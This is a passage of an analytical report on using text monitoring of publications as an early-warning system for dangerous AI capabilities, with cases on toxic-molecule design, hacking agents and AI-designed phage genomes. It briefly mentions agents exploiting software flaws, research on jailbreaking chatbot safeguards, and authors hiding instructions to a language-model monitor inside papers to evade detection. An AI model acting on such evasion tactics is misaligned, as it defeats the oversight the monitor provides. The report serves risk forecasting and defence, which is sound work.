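Text similarity is a poor way to tell whether a paper reports that a system has a capability or lacks it. "Agents can exploit this flaw" and "agents cannot exploit this flaw" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings would probably be close together. A monitor would also need a person or a language model to record what the system did, how often it succeeded and how much help it had.

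The next three cases show what such a monitor might have found. All are well known, and anyone choosing cases in hindsight tends to pick papers that led to new capabilities. The cases can therefore show what kind of warning was possible, but not how much warning is typical.

### Toxic molecules, 2016 to 2022

In March 2022, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They worked with an AI drug-design company that a Swiss government laboratory had invited to speak at a 2021 conference on new technologies and weapons. To prepare, they set their software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 that met their threshold, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic, but they didn't make any of the 40,000.

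The obvious basis for an early alarm is an October 2016 preprint, *Automatic chemical design using a data-driven continuous representation of molecules*. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues trained a neural network to propose new molecules with chosen properties and tried it on drug-like molecules. The abstract contains no reference to weapons, but it would have matched a task description such as "design a molecule with a given biological effect" reasonably closely. The alarm would have come five years and five months before the 2022 article.

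That figure overstates the monitor's lead time, because the 2022 article records when somebody checked for the capability rather than when it became possible. The researchers mostly combined a molecule-generating program and toxicity-prediction models that they already had, and the run took an afternoon. If another team could have done the same in 2018, the real lead time was about two years. The researchers had also finished the work in time for the 2021 conference, at least two months before their article came out.

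Chemists later published many papers on AI-designed molecules, nearly all about medicines or materials. A monitor that flagged the first paper would also have flagged many of the later ones.

The ability demonstrated in 2022 was also narrower than the headlines suggested. The article reported a list of candidate substances with predicted toxicity, not a weapon. If the task had been defined as "produce a new toxic substance", the article wouldn't count as the capability's arrival, and there would be no arrival date to compare with the 2016 alarm.

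### Hacking agents, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues posted *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*. They gave language models a web browser and other tools and had them attack test websites with 15 known kinds of weakness. GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15. GPT-4 had been available since March 2023, so anyone who had built similar tools could have had the same ability months before the preprint appeared.

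A follow-up that April was more useful as a forecast. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 15 real flaws in published software. It exploited 87% of them when given their public descriptions and 7% without them. An analyst could have concluded that models were already good at exploiting known flaws and that finding them unaided was the remaining obstacle.

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026. On April 7 it announced the model, which it gave only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The lead time of an alarm depends on which of these dates it is meant to precede:

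| Basis for the alarm | Internal use | Restricted release | General release of a similar model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preprint on websites, February 2024 | 25 months | 26 months | 28 months |
| Preprint on real flaws, April 2024 | 22 months | 24 months | 26 months |
| *Cybench*, August 2024 | 18 months | 20 months | 22 months |
| Anthropic's system card, April 2026 | −1 month | 0 months | 2 months |

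The notice of about two years was less useful than it looks, because the early papers gave no date. An analyst who read them in 2024 might have expected such a model in 2025 or in 2030. Lesser versions of the danger also arrived during those two years. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. The company had detected the campaign in September, 19 months after the first preprint.

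*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. A forecast based on the trend would therefore have predicted this ability too late. The review found the practical gain in finding flaws unclear.

On that estimate, the trend would have pointed to November 2026 for what Anthropic announced in April. A software company that had aimed to finish its defences six months before that date would have finished in May, a month after the announcement.

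The literature indicated long in advance that this kind of ability was coming, but gave no warning of the jump. The system card reported the jump six weeks too late to warn of the model's arrival, but it gave everyone outside the restricted programme two months' notice before a similar model went on general release.

### Bacteriophage genomes, 2024 to 2025

CSIS dates the work on AI-written virus genomes to 2026, but King, Driscoll and colleagues posted it as a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, in September 2025. The choice of date alone would change a calculated lead time by months.

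The preprint for the original Evo model, *Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*, could have prompted an alarm when Eric Nguyen, Michael Poli and colleagues posted it in February 2024. They had trained a language model on the genomes of microbes and bacteriophages and used it to write very long DNA sequences, but these lacked many of the genes that a living organism needs. The title names the goal, but the results show that the model hadn't reached it, and the successful preprint came almost 19 months later. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a text that preceded an ability.

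The true lead time was shorter, because the team had to make and test the viruses before writing up the results. The preprint doesn't establish when the first virus worked. A monitor who waited for Evo 2, in February 2025, would have had at most seven months' warning.

Unlike the 2022 work on toxic molecules, the September 2025 preprint reported a physical result, which required a laboratory as well as a model. The result was also harmless to people. An AI-written virus that can infect people may never be made, and the developers of Evo left viruses that infect humans out of the training data to make one less likely. If one is made, the preprint's lead over that hazardous capability would be the time between the two.

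### Whether past lags still hold

All of these lead times come from the past, and AI progress has been speeding up. The most striking recent evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for how well its models had done this since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure is the log-perplexity, or loss:

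$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The text has $N$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token $x_i$ after reading the ones before it. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) compared how well 13 models predicted the same text, which came from OpenAI's own code. From 2022 the loss (prediction error) fell by about 0.022 a year, and after February 2026 by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An improvement that used to take a year now took about seven weeks. If a dangerous ability appeared whenever the loss reached a certain level, a paper that once gave a year's notice would now give about seven weeks.

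There is good reason to doubt that abilities follow the loss so closely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't reflect what models later learn through reinforcement learning. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet abilities improved faster during that time than before. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of many benchmarks began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

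The reverse may have happened in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note about two capability indices that show no break matching the sudden fall in loss. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The fall in loss might also be a one-off. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the loss will not keep falling at the new rate, and anyone able to read the research would have had up to two years' warning before it took effect.

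Mowshowitz also reports a suggestion by the researcher Toby Ord that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. During the period, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and the sample of text was small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but doesn't rule it out.

The evidence that lags are shrinking is stronger for some abilities than for others. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures around when developers began training models to reason at length. The fourth measure, which showed no speedup, allows a model only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, unlike the work developers have been training models to do. A hacker's agent would have tools and could try many times, so progress in its abilities is more likely to have sped up too.

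The loss figures also show how late public information can be. OpenAI published them on November 22, nine months after the acceleration began in February 2026. Pachocki writes that the company hesitated to publish them because they would help competitors see where it stood.

AI agents are another reason the time between an ability's publication and its spread could shrink. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may become able to reproduce parts of a restricted biological tool from published papers, documentation, test data and open-source software. They might also help users restore abilities that a tool's developers had deliberately removed.

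A developer who publishes a paper but keeps the tool private can currently expect some delay before anyone copies the tool. Skilled researchers took six months to match AlphaFold 3. If an agent could do the same in two weeks, a monitor that flagged the paper on the day it was published would give two weeks' notice. Anyone deciding what to publish would then have to treat publishing the method as close to releasing the tool.

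The Frontier Model Forum reports experts' concern that agents could replicate closed tools from published papers, but it doesn't measure how well they can do this. It recommends that developers test their agents for this ability. The closest evidence is the RAND study, in which Lee and colleagues found agents unreliable at running existing tools. The study didn't test whether agents could rebuild a tool, which is largely programming, and agents are much better at programming than at running tools.

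## Whether text monitoring could serve as an early warning system

An index like the Global Risk Index ranks tools by level of concern. A warning system also needs a defined event to warn of, a threshold for raising the alarm, someone to receive it, and an action worth taking given how often the alarms are right.

Suppose the event to warn about is the release of a model that anyone can download and that can find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used server software without human help. The threshold might be met when two reviewers independently agree that published systems can already do every step but one. The warning would go to a national cybersecurity agency, which would commission a test and start looking for flaws in that software within 30 days. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports strong support among workshop participants for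 "if-then" thresholds like this, which tie a concrete trigger to a response chosen in advance.

The right response depends on precision. If $p$ is the precision, $B$ is the benefit of acting on a correct alarm and $C$ is the cost of acting on any alarm, then acting pays when:

$$pB>C$$

At a precision of 2.4%, as in the earlier example of screening 20,000 papers, the benefit of a correct alarm has to be more than 41 times the cost of responding to each alarm. Paying an expert $500 to read a flagged paper is worthwhile if a correct alarm is worth at least $20,500. Delaying a product at a cost of $5 million would require a benefit of at least $205 million.

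### Reports from people who find a capability

A 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities would give early warning without scanning any text. People who discover a dangerous ability in a model, such as a developer's testers or independent researchers, would report it to a coordinator, ideally in the US government. The coordinator would judge how urgent each report was and pass it privately to whoever could respond, such as an agency that protects power grids or the companies that synthesise DNA. The idea comes from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program often report it privately so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it.

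These reports would usually rest on an actual test, so they should be right far more often than a match between two texts. They could also cover models the public has never heard of. But somebody has to find the capability first and be willing to report it. The proposal, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, gives several reasons why people might keep quiet. For example, developers worry that the government will leak their trade secrets, and a researcher might have to break the law to confirm that a model can do something illegal. Many of the experts also thought existing definitions of a dual-use capability were too vague, which would also leave a text monitor without a clearly defined event to warn about.

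A text monitor doesn't depend on people volunteering information, and it can detect work that precedes a capability, but it covers only published text. The same coordinator could receive its alarms, as long as they were checked more thoroughly than a tester's report.

A register of known models would be a poor substitute for reading papers. Manlangit and colleagues compared two Epoch AI databases and found that the general one listed only the original version of RFdiffusion, a protein design tool, while the one for protein engineering listed three later versions.

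### Two-stage screening

The easiest design to defend uses text only to choose what people look at. A program flags papers, experts read them and discard most, and testers check whether an AI system can do the tasks described in the rest. Nobody restricts a tool or delays a release because of a similarity score. RAND plans to automate the flagging in its observatory.

This can be worth the money even when nearly all of the flags are wrong. In an invented example using the same 20,000 papers, 10 point to a new hazardous capability, an expert review costs $500 per paper, and a test costs $20,000. The experts send every relevant paper they read for testing, along with a tenth of the irrelevant ones, and the tests are always right. A strict text screen flags five of the relevant papers and 1% of the irrelevant ones, while a lenient screen flags eight of the relevant papers and 10% of the irrelevant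 ones. The alternative is to have experts read all 20,000 papers.

| | Papers read | Tests run | Total cost | Confirmed warnings | Cost per additional warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict screen | 205 | 25 | $0.6 million | 5 | $0.12 million |
| Lenient screen | 2,007 | 208 | $5.2 million | 8 | $1.5 million |
| No screen | 20,000 | 2,009 | $50.2 million | 10 | $22.5 million |

The last column is each row's extra cost over the row above, divided by its extra warnings. A confirmed warning costs about $120,000 with the strict screen. If a warning is worth $1 million, the strict screen is the best choice. At $10 million, the lenient screen is better, despite a precision of 0.4%. At $30 million, it is best to have experts read everything. A warning of a possible pandemic could easily be worth more than $30 million, in which case the similarity score would be useful mainly for deciding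 what to read first.

Most of the money is spent on tests, so a cheap trial before the full test could save a lot. AI research agents, which propose and run their own experiments, have a similar problem because they can think of far more experiments than they can run. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had a language model choose the most promising candidates first. The agent then took about 15 hours to match what it had previously achieved in 24. Its average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when the model only read the proposals, and to 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments. Skipping a paper could be more serious than skipping an experiment, since an agent can usually find another good experiment but the skipped paper could be the important one.

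An early alarm may come before any system has the ability. Current systems will then fail the test, but that doesn't make the alarm false, and testers should keep the test and run it on each new model. An early alarm is therefore most useful for deciding which test to build next. For tools that design pathogens, a full test might itself be dangerous, so experts may have to rely on harmless stand-ins and their own judgement.

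### Language models as readers

A language model could replace cosine similarity in the first stage and produce the record described earlier of what each paper's system did, including the steps it failed. GPT-4.1 scored biology preprints unreliably, so the operators would have to check these records against experts' answers.

Predicting what will work next is harder. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 records of past experiments and asked it how much various untried changes to the way an AI model is trained or run would help. They gave the same records to a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar past experiments. The researchers scored each method by how well its ranking of the changes matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. When the records came from the same research setting, Opus 5 averaged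 0.77 and the nearest-neighbour method 0.56. When they came from other settings, the scores were 0.73 and 0.36.

One case shows why predicting by resemblance failed. In the records, variants of a training method called Muon had mostly helped, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted that a similar change would improve results in a setting that already used Muon. The change made them worse. Opus 5 predicted the size of the decline almost exactly without seeing any records. These were records of experiments, but a monitor would have only papers, which often leave out failures.

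Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used papers to test whether models could predict which of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, would do better on a set of benchmarks. Ready-made models did no better than chance. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 pairs. At least one idea in each of these pairs was published after the model's training data ended.

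In a comparison with 25 researchers on 45 pairs, the system got 64.4% right and the researchers' majority vote got 48.9%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%.

Their most useful result for a monitor may be about abstracts. Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 42% on a sample of 600 pairs. (Scores could fall below 50% because the researchers marked an answer wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the ideas.) It scored 38.8% with abstracts of related papers and 53% with summaries of the full papers. A monitor that reads only abstracts may therefore lose much of the benefit of using a language model.

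Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on similar pairs. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. But their main test used ideas from the same years as the training data. It therefore shows that the model can judge ideas from a familiar period, and is weaker evidence that it can forecast. However, they report that the skill carried over to a later set of ideas from other fields.

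Choosing the better of two ideas is also easier than predicting whether and when something will happen. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions drawn from 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from a list of options 79% of the time. When it had to say whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". On yes-or-no questions of this kind about 100 advances in AI, people got 73% right, while GPT-4o got 52.5% with the same evidence. However, the people answered after many of the advances had happened, and might have half remembered some despite instructions to skip any they recognised.

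All six models also dated advances too late, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years. In a warning system, late forecasts would be worse than early ones. Some of this lateness comes from the test itself, which includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. A sensible guess of 2027 therefore always counts as late, and an advance that was expected in 2025 but still hasn't happened is left out.

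A monitor's operators also need to know which predictions to trust. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models and experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models got 14% to 26% right and the experts about 20%. But the experts were right about 80% of the time when they thought a result was predictable without doing the experiment, and about 5% of the time when they thought it wasn't. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. If a monitor relied on models like these, its operators couldn't make the alarms more accurate by keeping only the confident ones.

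Newer models may do much better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently models choose AI experiments when a separate program writes the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so results for models from early 2026 may already be out of date. But models in *TasteVal* see the result of each experiment before choosing the next, whereas a monitor might wait years to learn whether a prediction was right.

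### A backtest that could settle the dispute

None of these studies asked when AI would become able to do a dangerous task. A backtest of the whole method could go like this:

1. People who won't see the monitor's output write a list of tasks, with a standard for success on each. They record the first date on which an AI system met each standard, along with the evidence. The list includes tasks that AI still can't do.
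2. They publish the list, or a sealed copy of it, before anyone runs the monitor.
3. For each month from, say, 2018 to 2025, the researchers collect only what the public could read by then. They use the version of each preprint that was online at the time, and include a patent from the day the patent office published it, not from the day the inventor applied.
4. They choose the threshold using the early years and leave it alone for the later ones.
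5. They run the rival methods on the same dates and allow each the same number of alarms.

The simplest method to compare with the monitor is a keyword count, which might raise an alarm when the number of papers mentioning a task doubles in a year. Another method extends the trend in test scores. It works only for abilities that somebody was already measuring, so the researchers should compare it with the monitor only on those tasks. They should also compare the monitor with expert forecasts, but only those recorded at the time, and few of those exist.

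Text matching would be worth adding if, with the same number of alarms, it detected new capabilities that the other methods missed or detected them earlier. Researchers should measure the lead time from the alarm to the first system that could do the task, and report the time to public release separately.

A forecasting test needs to include tasks that AI can't yet do, because a list of only successes gives away the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in existing tests. For example, a question from 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who knows that the question was settled by 2025 can work out that the answer is no. At least 10% of the questions in one set were trivial for similar reasons.

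Some of the documents could come from *PreScience* (2026), a forecasting benchmark built from 98,000 recent AI-related papers, with records of their authors, topics and citations. Someone would still have to list the dangerous tasks and find the dates.

### Models that already know what happened

A language model trained in 2026 has been trained on text about the events of 2024. If it is given a paper from 2022 and predicts that AI will become able to hack websites, the prediction may come from that later text rather than from the paper.

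Even a faint memory can distort the results. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work out by how much. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, a model would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. A common way to score the forecast is to square the error, which gives 0.6², or 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, from 40% to 70%, the score becomes 0.3², or 0.09. Half of the knowledge has removed three-quarters of the error. In general, if memory moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth, the share of the error that it removes is:

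$$1-(1-w)^2=w(2-w)$$

The usual check for memorisation is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions that were settled after their training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, which the check would have mistaken for memorisation. Models have more information about the period just before their training data ends, so they can forecast the following months better than later ones without having seen the answers.

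Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this legitimate advantage from memory of the events. They suggest looking for a sudden jump in accuracy exactly where the training data ends, or comparing the model with one whose training ended before the events.

Telling a model to ignore everything after 2022 isn't enough. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models can't reliably identify which parts of their knowledge come from after a given date. It suggests splitting a model's reasoning into separate claims and using a program to check the date of each.

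Developers' stated cutoff dates can be wrong too. Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o that its knowledge ended in November 2023, a month after the cutoff OpenAI states, and it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. The answer may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a visit. The safest course is to use a model released before the events in the test.

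Cosine similarity has the same problem. When Paleka and colleagues searched the web for "wuhan" and asked for pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Similarly, an embedding model trained in 2026 might place the 2017 Transformer paper close to "write software", a connection that few people would have made in 2017. Paleka and colleagues suggest using older embedding models or weighted word counts.

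These precautions mean testing a weaker monitor than anyone would use today. To test a current model, its operators would have to seal its warnings now and wait to see whether they prove correct, as Gracia has done with lists of research topics.

### Too few events

Catching five of 10 capabilities would give only an imprecise estimate of the monitor's recall, as in the earlier example of 10 relevant papers. The 95% interval would run from roughly 24% to 76% by Wilson's method, which is less strict than the method used in that example. If the monitor caught 50 of 100, the interval would still run from 40% to 60%.

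It would be hard to show that one method was better than another. Suppose that the text monitor caught five arrivals that keyword counts missed, and keyword counts caught none that the monitor missed. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win five to nil by luck about 6% of the time:

$$2\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5\approx 0.06$$

So even a clean sweep of those five wouldn't reach the usual 5% standard of evidence.

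In practice the situation would be worse, because capabilities often arrive together. If one new model can suddenly do four of the tasks on the list, those four arrivals give little more evidence of how well the monitor works than one would.

The researchers could add harmless tasks, such as fixing a program or planning an ordinary laboratory experiment. That might give them hundreds of cases in which AI gained an ability, from which they could learn whether text matching predicts AI abilities at all. But they would then have to assume that it works equally well for dangerous abilities, which people may write about less openly.

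### Dangerous lists, evasion and the number of papers

A ranked list of the most dangerous publications would also help someone planning an attack, so Halstead would keep such reviews private. Manlangit and colleagues think the Global Risk Index leaves its tools unnamed for the same reason. In their own work, they likewise discussed only categories of tools and withheld the data linking particular tools to risks.

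A stolen list is more dangerous the further the checking has gone. In the costed example, the strict screen flags 205 papers, nearly all of them useless to an attacker, and experts and testers narrow these to five confirmed ones. The operators should therefore guard the confirmed list most closely. They can't do much to protect the first stage, because anyone can download the papers and a text model and run a similar search.

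Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the system works. The operators could publish the number of alarms and the share that proved correct, without naming any papers. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of each sealed list, which would let an auditor confirm later that nobody had changed the list.

Authors may try to avoid detection. A company could describe a hacking agent as a tool for "automated software maintenance", or leave out the most revealing results. Most researchers want people to find their work, so few would do this at first. That could change if flagged work faced delays, inspections or bad publicity. Changing the vocabulary would fool a keyword search more easily than a language model that reads the whole paper, though an author could hide instructions to the model in the text.

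AI is also making papers easier to produce. Wang and colleagues, for example, disclose that they used it to write and debug code, help interpret the results and draft parts of their paper. If the number of papers doubled to 40,000 while the number of relevant ones stayed at 10, the strict screen would raise about 400 false alarms instead of 200. Its precision would fall from 2.4% to 1.2%, and experts would spend about twice as long reading flagged papers. Language models could read the extra papers cheaply, but an expert would still have to check every paper flagged. The operators could raise the threshold to keep the workload steady, but they would miss more of the relevant papers.
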